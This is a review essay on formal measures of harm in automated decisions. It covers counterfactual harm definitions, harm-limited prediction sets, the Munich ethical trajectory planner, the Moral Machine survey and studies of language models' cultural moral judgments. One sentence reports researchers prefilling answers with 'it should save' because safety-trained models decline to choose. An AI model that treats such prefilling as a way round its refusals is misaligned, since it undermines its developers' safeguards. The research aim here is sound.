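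Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl objected that a rational decision-maker shouldn't exclude counterfactual considerations. In *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, Sarvet and Stensrud (2024) reply with a general proof that the two analyses agree about harm, and conclude that both camps would make the same decisions in uncontroversial settings. But under harm aversion, where harm weighs more than benefit, the two approaches can recommend different treatments even if the only outcomes are life and death, as Sawant and Stensrud (2025) point out in *Counterfactual Harm*.

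Sawant and Stensrud describe another problem, which arises only with three or more options. In their hypothetical example, patients with latent tuberculosis can have one of six outcomes, ranked from worst to best: death, infection resistant to strong antibiotics, infection resistant to weak antibiotics, latent infection, cure with side effects, and cure without side effects.

| Option | Results |
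|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die, 5/6 keep the latent infection |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 resistant to strong antibiotics, 1/2 cured with side effects |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 resistant to weak antibiotics, 1/6 cured without side effects |

Compared with no treatment, strong antibiotics benefit between a half and two thirds of patients and harm the rest. The same limits apply to weak antibiotics compared with strong ones. A doctor who switches whenever a drug helps at least as many patients as it harms would therefore move from no treatment to strong antibiotics, and then to weak ones. Yet compared with no treatment, weak antibiotics harm at least two thirds of patients. The ranking is circular because the rule counts how many patients do better or worse but ignores by how much.

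Richens and colleagues' definition partly avoids this objection because it measures the size of each harm. If the default stays fixed, every option gets a single score, so the ranking can't be circular. The problem returns if the default is whatever treatment is currently standard. Suppose the six outcomes have utilities of 1 to 6. All three options then have an expected utility of 3.5, and switching between any two of them harms somebody. An agent with any positive λ would stay with whichever option came first, so the treatment would depend on the order in which the drugs were invented.

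Ranking the options by expected utility avoids circles, but the order depends on which utilities are chosen. Sawant and Stensrud give two sets of utilities, on a scale of 0 to 10, that both respect the agreed ranking of the six outcomes. With utilities of 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10, strong antibiotics are the best option and no treatment is the worst. With 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10, the order of the options is reversed.

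### A rival definition

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, replace the default action with a default utility, a level of well-being that the person could reasonably expect. An action harms someone if it causes an outcome below that level instead of a better one that another action would have produced. On this view, people who disagree about whether a doctor harms a suffering patient by euthanasia may only disagree about the default.

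The main example is a driverless car that finds a stationary car in its path. A collision is 8 seconds away, but the driver, Bob, would need 10 seconds to take over. The car steers into the safety fence and injures Bob, though less badly than the collision would have. Bob says he could have swerved into the oncoming lane and back if the car had alerted him.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, extend the definition to amounts:

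harm = max(0, min(d, u′) − u)

Here u is the person's actual utility, u′ is the utility that an alternative would have produced, and d is the default utility. The program calculates this for every alternative that meets the causal condition and keeps the largest result. Suppose being unhurt is worth 1, hitting the fence 0.6 and the collision 0.2, and the default is 1. If the collision was the only alternative, the car did Bob no harm. If Bob's manoeuvre would have worked, the harm is 0.4. If the default is instead set at 0.6, on the grounds that nobody can expect to escape such a situation unhurt, the harm is 0 in both cases.

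Under this definition, treatment 1 harms the 16 per cent of patients who die on it but would have survived on treatment 2. Treatment 2 harms the 20 per cent it kills, presumably because the drug causes those deaths even when patients would otherwise have died of something else. Beckers and colleagues agree with Richens and colleagues that treatment 1 is less harmful, but object to comparing each treatment only with no treatment.

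They also object to the simple counterfactual test. Suppose a military drone bombs a refugee camp after mistaking it for the camp of rebels who are about to massacre the refugees. If the drone had done nothing, the rebels would have killed them all, so the bombing left the refugees no worse off. Yet it surely harmed them. Beckers and colleagues deal with such cases by letting the program hold some facts fixed, such as that the rebels never attacked. With that fixed, the refugees would have lived if the drone hadn't bombed them.

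Richens and colleagues have their own way of holding facts fixed, which they call path-specific harm. If Alice robs Bob just before Eve would have done so, the total harm is zero, but the direct harm, with Eve's behaviour fixed, is the value of what Alice took. It is hard to know when to use which measure. Suppose Alice steals $1 from Bob, which happens to stop Eve from stealing $2, or shoots a captive to spare him from being tortured to death by Eve. Richens and colleagues use direct harm for the theft and total harm for the shooting, because those give the intuitive answers. But the two cases have the same causal model, so a program that has only the model couldn't make that choice.

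In return, they offer counterexamples to the rival definition. In one, a soldier is drowning, and his officer can try to rescue him. One enemy sniper will shoot the soldier if the officer tries, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank and the second sniper kills the soldier, who would have died either way. But if the program holds fixed that the first sniper didn't shoot, a rescue would have succeeded, so it classifies the officer as having harmed the soldier.

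Another counterexample concerns the default utility. Bob has $1, Alice steals some of his money, and Eve, out of pity, gives him the same amount. Bob ends up with $1, so if the default is $1, Alice did no harm. To count the whole theft as harm, the default would have to be at least $1 plus the amount stolen, but it is hard to see why Bob should expect to have more money when more is stolen from him.

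The rival definition is also harder to compute, since the program must search through every alternative and every set of facts it might hold fixed. Richens and colleagues say this makes the definition unusable even for the aripiprazole model, where the dose can take any value. Their own definition therefore seems better suited to choosing a dose in advance. Beckers and colleagues have the stronger argument when several treatments were available and a family wants to know whether the hospital's choice harmed their relative.

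Beckers and colleagues compare a policy that is certain to harm one particular person with a policy that gives each of n people a 1/n chance of the same harm. The total expected harm is the same, but many people object more to singling out a victim. One proposal is to transform each person's probability of harm before adding up the expected harm across people. Suppose n is 1,000. If the transformation reduces each person's 1/1,000 chance to zero, the second policy counts as harmless. If it raises that chance to 1/200, the second policy counts as five times as harmful as the first. Psychologists have observed people both neglecting small probabilities and exaggerating them, so their findings don't determine which transformation to use.

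### Keeping harm below a limit

Harm can also serve as a hard constraint. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) studies software that helps an expert classify cases, such as images of skin conditions, by giving them a shortlist of answers they must choose from. Shortlists can raise average accuracy, but they can also do harm when an expert who would have been right alone gets a case wrong because of the list.

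The user sets a limit, α, on how often such harm occurs on average. A threshold in the software controls the length of the lists. At one extreme, the list contains only the software's top answer. At the other, it contains every possible answer, so the expert is effectively working alone. The method looks for all the thresholds that keep average harm at or below α.

Estimating how often the software causes harm requires an assumption about how experts would behave, because harm is counterfactual. The stronger of two possible assumptions is that removing wrong answers from a list never turns an expert's right answer into a wrong one. The software can then cause harm only by leaving out the correct answer, and developers can estimate how often this happens from records of experts working alone, without deploying the software. But nobody can test the assumption, because it concerns what the same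 expert would have done with a different list.

The weaker assumption is that shorter lists containing the correct answer don't reduce experts' average success rate. An experiment can test this assumption, but the assumption gives only a range for the harm. Suppose that experts working alone get 800 of 1,000 cases right, and that the shortlist omits the correct answer in 30 of those 800 and includes it in 170 of the 200 they get wrong. Under the stronger assumption, which nobody can check, the harm is 0.03 and satisfies an α of 0.05. Under the weaker one, it could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.03 + 0.17 = 0.20, so the software would fail the same limit.

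Straitouri and colleagues tested the method on human predictions from two earlier studies and found a trade-off between accuracy and harm. A strict α can therefore rule out the threshold at which experts would make the fewest mistakes, much as a high λ can rule out the treatment with the best survival rate. Because α limits only the average harm, a system could meet the limit even if its harm fell mainly on one group of patients.

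### Inferring harm from behaviour

A regulator might want to know how much harm a system expects its own decisions to cause. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask how well an observer could infer this from the system's behaviour. They assume that the system chooses what it believes to be best, and that its causal model correctly predicts the results of each decision in the environment where the observer watches it. They show that even then, the observer can only put bounds on the expected harm.

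The reason is the same as in the medical trial. Systems can agree about every survival rate but hold different beliefs about who would have survived untreated. A system that prescribes treatment 2 might believe that the treatment harms nobody, or that all of the 20 per cent who die would have lived without it. Bellot and colleagues find that fairness is even harder to infer. They show that any observed behaviour is compatible with the system believing that a person would have fared the same as a member of another group.

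An observer would have similar trouble measuring λ. Suppose a system estimates that treatment 1 harms nobody, and switches to treatment 2 only when that raises survival by more than 5 percentage points. Then λ times the expected harm of treatment 2 is 0.05. The system could have a λ of 0.5 and an expected harm of 0.1, or a λ of 1 and an expected harm of 0.05. To tell these apart, the observer would need the system's estimates of how patients who took one treatment would have fared on the other.

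## Sharing out risk on the road: the Munich trajectory planner

A driverless car passing between a truck and a cyclist has to choose how much room to leave on each side. Moving towards the cyclist endangers the cyclist, and moving towards the truck endangers the car's passengers. On almost every trip everyone arrives safely either way, but over millions of trips the choice affects who gets hurt. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner from the Technical University of Munich that makes this choice with explicit formulas for fairness.

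### From a planned path to a risk

The planner generates many possible trajectories, each a path and a speed for the next two seconds. It estimates the risk that each one poses to each road user and discards any that exceed a risk limit, unless all of them do. It then gives each remaining trajectory a penalty score, and the car follows the one with the lowest. The planner repeats this process every tenth of a second.

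Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would cause. A neural network predicts where each road user will be, as a bell-shaped probability distribution centred on the most likely position. The planner calculates the probability of a collision from how much of this distribution overlaps the car's planned position. It calculates the risk at every moment of the trajectory and uses the highest value.

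Harm runs from 0 to 1 and is an estimate of the probability of serious injury, fitted to American accident records. It depends mainly on how abruptly the collision changes a person's velocity:

change for A = (mass of B / (mass of A + mass of B)) × speed of A relative to B

If a 1,500 kg car hits a cyclist who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle, at a relative speed of 10 metres per second, the cyclist's velocity changes by about 9.4 metres per second and the car's by 0.6. The planner uses an S-shaped curve to convert each change into harm. It has separate curves for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists, who suffer more harm from the same change.

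In the accident records, a crash on the driver's side also looked worse than the same crash on the other side, only because the driver's seat is always occupied and the passenger's often isn't. Geisslinger and colleagues made the two sides equal, since otherwise the planner would have counted hitting a passenger as less harmful than hitting a driver. They left out age and gender.

### Three costs and an example

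Let n be the number of risks the planner compares, R the risk to a road user and H the harm. The planner uses four principles.

| Principle | Cost of a trajectory | Source in ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest average risk | J_B = sum of all R / n | Utilitarianism |
| Equality | J_E = average difference in R over all pairs | Equal treatment of people |
| Protection of the worst-off | J_M = (largest H)^γ | John Rawls's theory of justice |
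| Responsibility | J_R = sum of r × R, where r is a person's share of responsibility | Those who create a risk should answer for it |

Suppose one trajectory gives the car's passenger and a cyclist a risk of 0.02 each, while another gives the passenger 0.001 and the cyclist 0.035. The average risk is 0.02 on the first and 0.018 on the second, so the second trajectory is better by the first principle. The difference between the two people's risks is 0 on the first and 0.034 on the second. If we add the average and the difference with equal weight, the totals are 0.02 and 0.052, and the planner chooses the first trajectory. It makes the same choice whenever the weight on equality is more than about 6 per cent of the weight on average risk.

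The third principle depends only on harm, so applying it requires more information. Suppose the risks of 0.02 come from a 5 per cent chance of a harm of 0.4, and the risk of 0.035 from a 14 per cent chance of a harm of 0.25, which is also the worst harm on that trajectory. Protecting the worst-off now favours the second trajectory, because its worst collision would be milder. The effect on the total depends on γ (gamma), an exponent that shrinks the harm term to roughly the size of the others. With all three weights equal and γ at 3, the totals are 0.084 and 0.068, so the planner chooses the second trajectory. With γ at 4, they are 0.046 and 0.056, so it chooses the first.

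Ignoring probability is hard to defend here, because the planner has already calculated the probabilities. Rawls proposed his principle for the basic institutions of a society, and defended it partly by arguing that people choosing those institutions would have no probabilities to rely on.

The equality term has a different fault. Suppose the cyclist's risk is 0.035 whatever the car does, and the car can give its passenger a risk of either 0.001 or 0.035. With equal weights on average risk and equality, the first option scores 0.052 and the second 0.035, where lower is better. If the worst possible harm is the same in both, the planner chooses the second option, which raises the passenger's risk 35-fold without helping the cyclist. Philosophers call this levelling down. With these formulas it can happen whenever the weight on equality is more than half the weight on average risk, however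 many people are involved.

### Responsibility and a faulty equation

The fourth principle gives less weight to the risk to people who created the danger, such as a pedestrian who runs out in front of the car, counting on it to brake. The planner works out the area each road user could reach without breaking the traffic rules. If a possible collision lies outside that area, the road user is responsible for it, and r is above 0. Drivers also get a small r just for bringing a heavy vehicle onto the road.

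The preprint combines the principles in this equation:

J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_B

The last term is a slip, because according to the text it should contain the responsibility cost, J_R. As printed, the first and last terms cancel, so the planner ignores average risk. Merely replacing the last J_B with J_R would be worse, because J_B is an average and J_R is a sum. With two road users and an r of 0.8 for the pedestrian, the pedestrian's risk would enter the cost with a weight of 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3 times w_B, so the car would lower its cost by endangering the pedestrian.

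Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, warns of this danger and gives a corrected version:

J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − (w_B / n) J_R

The pedestrian's risk now has a weight of (1 − 0.8) / 2 = 0.1 times w_B. As long as r is below 1, the average and responsibility terms together cannot reward the car for endangering anyone.

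The equality term can still make the planner gain from raising one person's risk even if nobody else benefits. If a truck driver has run a red light and is much safer than the cyclist beside the truck, the weights that Geisslinger eventually used would make the planner gain from raising the driver's risk when r is above about 0.55. This may never arise, because the right values of r for different offences are still an open question.

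### Weights from a survey

The preprint doesn't recommend any weights. It uses equal ones for illustration and proposes surveys to find better ones, which might differ between countries. Geisslinger then ran an online survey in which participants chose between two ways of sharing out risk between two strangers. The survey didn't specify the strangers' age, gender or vehicle, and participants didn't know which of the two they might be, an idea from Rawls.

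In one question, option A gave one person an 80 per cent chance of a harm of 0.6 and kept the other safe. Option B gave one person a 70 per cent chance of a harm of 0.4 and the other a 20 per cent chance of a harm of 1, the worst possible. The average risk is 0.24 in both. Option B is better on equality and option A is better for the worst-off, each by 0.4. Anyone who chose A therefore gave more weight to the worst-off than to equality. Nine such answers narrow down a person's three weights, and when the answers conflict, the program picks the weights that contradict them least.

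Removing people who had answered a question in under two seconds left 247 participants. Their average weights were 53.5 per cent for average risk, 34.7 per cent for the worst-off and 11.7 per cent for equality. These weights avoid levelling down because the weight on equality is less than half the weight on average risk. For 80.6 per cent of participants, some set of weights fitted all nine answers, compared with about 7 per cent for random answers, so the three principles describe most people's choices in the survey fairly well.

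The averages are a weaker basis for policy. About 80 per cent of participants were men, and most were German and young. Participants also disagreed widely, most of all about how much weight to give the worst-off, where their answers ranged over about 85 percentage points. Geisslinger calls the average a compromise rather than a consensus, and suggests that later surveys ask people which settings they could accept instead of which they prefer.

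The weight on the worst-off also works differently in the survey and in the car. The survey questions use the largest harm unchanged, while the planner raises it to the power γ. Harms of 0.6 and 1 are 0.4 apart in the survey, but with γ at 10 they would be 0.99 apart in the planner. Harms of 0.2 and 0.6, also 0.4 apart in the survey, would be less than 0.01 apart. A weight of 35 per cent could therefore have much more or much less influence on the road than participants intended.

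### Two thousand simulated scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios from Europe, the United States and China. Some came from recordings of real traffic, and others were designed to be dangerous. They compared it with a standard planner that ignored risk and a selfish one that minimised only the risk to its own car. With equal weights, the ethical planner exposed pedestrians and cyclists to much less risk than the selfish one did, and its own passengers to slightly more. The results for harm in the accidents that occurred were less clear, and people outside the car fared about the same under both planners.

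Geisslinger repeated the test with the survey's weights. The table shows the total harm from all the simulated accidents. Since harm is a probability of serious injury, each total is roughly the expected number of seriously injured people.

| Planner | Own car | Pedestrians and cyclists | Other vehicles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.30 | 7.75 | 8.63 | 28.68 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.41 | 3.16 | 15.54 |
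| Average risk only | 9.32 | 1.58 | 4.00 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 0.89 | 4.61 | 20.24 |
| Worst-off only | 16.26 | 5.10 | 6.55 | 27.91 |
| All three, survey weights | 9.48 | 1.50 | 4.23 | 15.21 |

The combined planner reduced harm to pedestrians and cyclists by 1.91 compared with the selfish planner. Harm to its own car rose by 0.51, the shift Geisslinger and colleagues wanted. But harm to people in other vehicles rose by 1.07, about two thirds of the total increase.

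Most of the benefit came from considering risk at all. Even the selfish planner caused less than half as much harm to pedestrians and cyclists as the standard one, presumably because avoiding collisions to protect the car also protects everyone else. Adding the extra principles to the principle of lowest average risk brought little benefit. It reduced harm to pedestrians and cyclists by a further 0.08 but raised total harm by 0.31. Protecting the worst-off did badly as the sole principle, even for pedestrians and cyclists, though the survey had given it about a third of the weight.

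Differences this small, from so few accidents, could easily change with another set of scenarios. The simulated traffic also followed fixed paths and never reacted to the car, so a vehicle behind might drive into it when a real driver would have braked. For the same reason, both tests left out responsibility. The collision probabilities cover only uncertainty about where others will go, not the chance that the car's sensors miss someone.

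According to Geisslinger, an observer could hardly tell the ethical planner from the selfish one in a single scenario, because their trajectories usually differ so little. An inspector would have to examine the code or observe a very large number of trips to find out which one a manufacturer had installed.

### How much risk is acceptable

The four principles share out risk but don't set a limit on it. The planner does this with a maximum acceptable risk, R_max. In one simulation, a car came up behind a slow scooter on a country road with heavy oncoming traffic. Without a limit, the car overtook because the time saved outweighed the risk. With R_max set to one in ten million, it stayed behind the scooter, although nobody had programmed a rule about overtaking.

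R_max works as a hard constraint as long as at least one trajectory satisfies it. If none does, the planner considers all of them again, ignores speed and comfort, and minimises J_risk alone. Setting R_max to zero would not make the car perfectly safe, because the planner would be in this emergency mode almost all the time. The bell-shaped predictions never quite reach zero, so every trajectory near another road user would break the limit.

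Geisslinger and colleagues argue that society already sets such limits indirectly, since a speed limit trades some safety for faster traffic. They don't propose a value for R_max, but Geisslinger tried several with the combined planner. Total harm fell from 15.21 without a limit to 14.13 with a limit of one in a thousand, 13.32 with one in ten thousand and 12.00 with one in a hundred thousand. At one in a million it rose to 12.73, probably because slowing down or stopping can cause accidents when the surrounding traffic doesn't react.

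The limit of one in a hundred thousand, R_max, applies to a plan for two seconds, and an hour contains 1,800 such periods. A car that was always exactly at the limit would have a 1.8 per cent chance of seriously injuring someone every hour, or about one serious injury in 56 hours of driving. In practice most trajectories are far below the limit, but R_max is still not a safety standard for the car as a whole. A regulator with a target for injuries per hour would need to know how often the car comes close to the limit before converting that target into a value for R_max.

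*Maximum Acceptable Risk as Criterion for Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicle Trajectory Planning*, a later paper from the same university, looks for a socially acceptable level of risk by weighing risks against benefits, as regulators do when they register medicines. Official rules mostly express acceptable risk in words. Geisslinger and colleagues quote a United Nations framework document under which an automated vehicle "shall not cause any non-tolerable risk". In the European Union, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, and its current version dates from March 2026. *EU ADS Type Approval*, a set of notes on the regulation, summarises its safety target as freedom from "unreasonable safety risks" for occupants and other road users. To show that a vehicle meets the target, a manufacturer needs a basis for comparison,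 acceptance criteria and validation targets. These standards are for approving a system on particular kinds of road, and an engineer would still have to choose R_max.

### The German and European rules

Geisslinger and colleagues present their planner as consistent with official ethical guidance, especially that of Germany and the European Union. Rule 9 of the German Ethics Commission's *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) forbids using victims' age, gender, or physical or mental constitution in crash decisions. The planner complies, since its harm model uses only masses, speeds, angles and whether a person is inside a vehicle. But an 80-year-old pedestrian is more likely than a 25-year-old to be seriously injured by the same impact, so a planner that ignores age underestimates the older person's risk and gives them less protection than its own principles require.

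Rule 9 also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, but under the same rule, general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. The Ethics Commission explains the difference by comparing such programming to compulsory vaccination. A vaccine may harm a few people, but nobody knows beforehand whom, and it lowers the risk for everyone. Programming a car to minimise the number of victims could likewise be justified if it reduced every road user's risk "in equal measure".

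Geisslinger concludes that the planner meets this condition. In the simulations, whether it does depends on which planner it is compared with. Every group was safer than under the standard planner, although harm fell by 81 per cent for pedestrians and cyclists and by 23 per cent for the car's own passengers. Passengers and people in other vehicles were worse off than under the selfish planner. The comparison with vaccination also fits the planner as a general policy better than it fits a single manoeuvre. When the car moves over to give a cyclist more room, nobody knows whether there will be an accident, but the planner has calculated exactly whose risk it is raising. A defender of the planner has to argue that everybody gains over a lifetime of being sometimes a cyclist and sometimes a passenger. That is plausible for many people, but not for those who never cycle.

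Under the same rule, people involved in creating a traffic risk must not sacrifice those who aren't. Geisslinger relies on the responsibility principle to satisfy this, but the simulations left that principle out. The Ethics Commission thought it reasonable to save as many people as possible when several are already in imminent danger and the car can only choose how many die, but it could not reach full agreement. The planner's formulas always give an answer, even in such a case.

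The European Commission's expert group published 20 recommendations in 2020. According to Geisslinger and colleagues, these treat dilemmas as an extreme case of managing risk and call for "shared ethical principles" instead of a single one. They also call on manufacturers to redress inequalities in vulnerability among road users. The planner follows this advice closely. The preprint claims to be in line with all 20 recommendations, but Geisslinger identifies only four as relevant to how a car makes decisions, since others concern matters such as data. One of the four calls for user choice, and the planner offers none, except that different manufacturers might sell different settings.

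Some of this guidance has become law. According to Geisslinger, the 2022 regulation forbids weighting people by personal characteristics or valuing the lives of people outside the vehicle less than those of people inside it. The selfish planner would break the second rule, but a breach would be hard to detect in a real car because the two planners drive almost alike.

### Whose estimate of the risk

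All the planner's probabilities are based on what its own car knows. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026), Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues object that the same manoeuvre can look safe from one vehicle and dangerous from another. For example, a car may measure the gap precisely before cutting in ahead of a driver who didn't see it coming because it overtook through their blind spot.

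Tolksdorf and colleagues therefore calculate two risks for each possible collision. One combines the car's uncertainty about the other road user with how severe the collision would be for the car. The other combines the other road user's uncertainty about the car with how severe it would be for that person. An egoistic planner minimises the first, an altruistic planner the second, and a collective planner the average of the two. The car can't observe the other road user's uncertainty, so they set it by hand to low, moderate or high.

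They ran 683 scenarios of junctions, merging and motorway driving, again with traffic that didn't react. Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective one reduced the risk cost for each other road user by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent and raised the car's own by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent. The altruistic planner had the worst overall result because it put so much risk on the car. The collective planner accelerated into a narrow gap between two vehicles when other road users' uncertainty about the car was low, but slowed down and merged into a wider gap behind both vehicles when that uncertainty was higher.

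The percentages measure the quantity that the collective planner was minimising, so an improvement was to be expected. They don't show how many injuries the planner would prevent. A car may wrong a driver by startling them as well as by hitting them, but not to the same degree. Startling and hitting are still connected, because drivers who haven't noticed a car are more likely to steer into it.

Tolksdorf and colleagues say that the Munich planner doesn't account for asymmetry in either uncertainty or severity. They are right about uncertainty but seem wrong about severity, since the planner's harm formula gives the cyclist and the car very different values for the same collision. They also report a published criticism that some of the planner's ethical principles have been taken out of context and can directly oppose each other. Geisslinger and colleagues would accept that the principles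 can oppose each other, because they combine several so that each can correct the others.

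## The Moral Machine: crash dilemmas answered differently by country

The Munich planner does not use the age, gender or social status of the people it might hit, but many people would. For *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) built a website that showed visitors a driverless car whose brakes had failed. Visitors chose whether the car stayed on course and killed one group or swerved and killed another. Between June 2016 and December 2017, about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories made 39.6 million of these decisions.

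Visitors saw 13 dilemmas per session. One was entirely random, and two focused on each of six features: species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status. In every dilemma, the website also chose at random which group would die if the car did nothing, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. With these three, there were nine features and about 26 million possible dilemmas.

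Because the website varied the features at random, the researchers could isolate the effect of each one by averaging over the others. The average effect of age is the share of dilemmas in which the young group survived minus the share in which the elderly group did:

average effect of age = 0.745 − 0.255 = 0.49

Awad and colleagues report the 0.49, and the two shares follow from it because exactly one group survives each crash. The table shows the direction and rough strength of all nine preferences and how they differed between three groups of countries.

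| Preference | Strength worldwide | Differences between groups of countries |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | Strong | Much weaker in the Southern group |
| More lives over fewer | Strong | Stronger in individualistic countries |
| Young over elderly | Strong (0.49) | Much weaker in the Eastern group, much stronger in the Southern |
| Legal over illegal crossing | Moderate | About the same in all three |
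| Higher over lower status | Weaker but clear | Much weaker in the Eastern group, much stronger in the Southern |
| Fit over less fit | Weaker but clear | Strong in the Southern group |
| Women over men | Weaker but clear | Strong in the Southern group |
| Pedestrians over passengers | Weak | About the same in all three |
| Staying on course over swerving | Weak | Some variation |

As with the trolley ratings, people could be split in a way the average doesn't show, with about half always saving the young and the rest ignoring age.

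### Three groups of countries

Awad and colleagues calculated the nine effects for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents. A clustering program then grouped countries that had similar answers. The Western group contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern group includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern group consists of Latin America, France and some places with French influence.

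Before running the program, the researchers rescaled the effects to give all nine the same spread across countries. A feature on which countries barely differ therefore counted as much as one on which they differ widely. The groups are good evidence that the differences follow a geographical and cultural pattern, but they don't show how large the differences are.

Some of the differences are linked to a country's institutions. People in countries that are poorer or have a weaker rule of law were more tolerant of pedestrians who cross illegally, presumably because they see such rules broken more often. The preference for saving women was stronger in countries where women's health and survival are better. People in countries with greater economic inequality more strongly preferred to save those of higher status, with a correlation of 0.41. Awad and colleagues suggest that regular exposure to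 inequality may shape people's moral preferences, or that egalitarian norms may affect both inequality and preferences, but they don't claim to have identified the cause.

Differences between individuals mattered less. About 490,000 users reported their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion, and none of these reversed any of the nine preferences. Men, for example, also preferred to save women, though less strongly than women did.

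### Turning the answers into a score

Awad and colleagues describe the three strongest preferences as possible building blocks for machine ethics. An engineer could use only the direction of each preference and require a car to save humans before pets and the many before the few, regardless of the size of each effect. Or the engineer could treat the sizes as targets for the machine to reproduce.

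*Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) took the second approach with 19 language models. Its dataset, MultiTP, contains 460 crash dilemmas in each of 107 languages, produced with Google Translate, and presents the two groups in both orders. The researchers started each answer for the model with text ending in "it should save", because safety-trained models often decline to choose.

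For each of the six main features, they recorded how often the model saved humans, the larger group, the young, women, the fit or those of higher status. They then compared these six shares with the human ones:

misalignment = √(sum over the six features of (human share − model share)²)

The score is 0 if the model matches people exactly, and cannot exceed √6, or about 2.45. Since the human data are for countries and the models' answers are for languages, a country with several languages gets an average weighted by the number of speakers. This method is rough because Spanish, for instance, is spoken in Spain and across most of Latin America, where people's preferences differ from those in Spain.

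Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3 8B were the only models to score below 0.6, which corresponds to a gap of about 24 percentage points on every feature. GPT-4o Mini was furthest from human preferences. The models with the worst scores tended to favour women especially strongly. For most models, the score had no significant relation to how many people speak a language. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, scored 0.38 in Chinese, 0.58 in English and 0.37 in Luxembourgish.

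These models are now old, but the score has a more lasting problem. GPT-4o Mini did badly largely because it chose so consistently. It always saved humans over pets, whereas people sometimes saved the pets, so the formula counts its consistency as an error. Suppose people in some country gave the answers in the second column of this table, and one car always follows the majority while another tosses a coin.

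| Preference | People | Majority car | Coin-tossing car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.80 | 1 | 0.5 |
| More lives over fewer | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Young over elderly | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Higher over lower status | 0.65 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Fit over less fit | 0.60 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Women over men | 0.55 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Misalignment** | **0** | **0.81** | **0.50** |

The second car would toss a coin to choose between a child and a dog, yet it gets the better score. It would even beat 0.6, which most of the language models failed to reach. Matching the shares makes much more sense for a model whose job is to report how opinion in a country divides than for a car, which has to act. Nobody wants a car to hit the child in one crash out of five just because a fifth of the answers favoured the dog.

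The status comparison is also flawed because Jin and colleagues count doctors as high in status and criminals as low. In the original survey, both were extra characters outside the nine features. A model that saves a doctor rather than a criminal may be responding to the doctor's usefulness or the criminal's guilt, which is different from preferring an executive to a homeless person.

### Do models know that countries differ?

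A model could also score badly in many countries because it gives nearly the same answer for all of them. Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?*, using the World Values Survey, in which people in 55 countries rated how justifiable they found 19 kinds of behaviour, such as divorce and tax evasion. With ratings on a scale from −1 to 1, the variance between countries averaged 0.075 in the survey but only 0.004 to 0.021 in the five models they analysed. Two of the models ranked homosexuality among the topics on which countries agree most, although it is one of the most divisive.

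This is good evidence that those models compressed the differences between cultures, but the models were very small, the largest with 774 million parameters. The survey averages are also flawed because the researchers entered missing answers as 0 on a scale that starts at 1 for "never justifiable", apparently believing this wouldn't affect the averages. It lowers them, so countries where more people declined to answer look more disapproving than they are.

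Larger models do better, though how much better depends on the method. In *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models*, Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to rate each behaviour once for each country, and its ratings correlated with the World Values Survey at 0.50. In *EvalMORAAL*, Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri (2025) had the same model first recall the local norms and reason about them, and averaged five answers. The correlation was 0.89. Claude 3 Opus, the best of their 20 models, reached 0.90. Across all 20 models, the average correlation was 0.82 for Western regions but 0.61 for the rest of the world.

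Even a correlation of 0.90 doesn't rule out compression. The correlation is calculated across every combination of country and behaviour, and people nearly everywhere condemn theft more than divorce. A model that gave each behaviour its worldwide average in every country could therefore achieve a high correlation. These studies also asked models to describe a country's morals, and a model that describes them accurately may not apply them in its own decisions.

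### Adjusting a model with simulated locals

Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement*, tried to bring models' decisions closer to local preferences without retraining them. Their method, DISCA, simulates a small panel of people from each country. It has four steps:

1. The model answers each dilemma as four personas from the country: a young, a middle-aged and an older person, and a national average. The descriptions are based on the World Values Survey. The program records how strongly the model favours one option over the other in each role.
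2. The program averages the four results and moves the model's own answer towards that average.
3. It searches for a small further adjustment that no persona strongly objects to. It runs the search twice and keeps less of the adjustment if the two runs disagree, which tends to happen when the personas disagree.
4. It pulls the result towards a running average of its earlier decisions for the same country.

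The researchers use the human answers to the crash dilemmas only for scoring, not as input to the program. They tested DISCA on MultiTP dilemmas for 20 countries with seven models. Misalignment fell by 10 to 24 per cent on six models and by 3 per cent on the smallest. Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, had the largest relative improvement, from 0.454 to 0.346. Simply describing the country's values in the prompt barely changed the score, which was 0.452.

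Disagreement among the personas gives the method its name but contributes little to the result. When Dao-Sy and colleagues removed the third step, average misalignment fell very slightly on all seven models. Most of the gain came from the panel's average and the running average.

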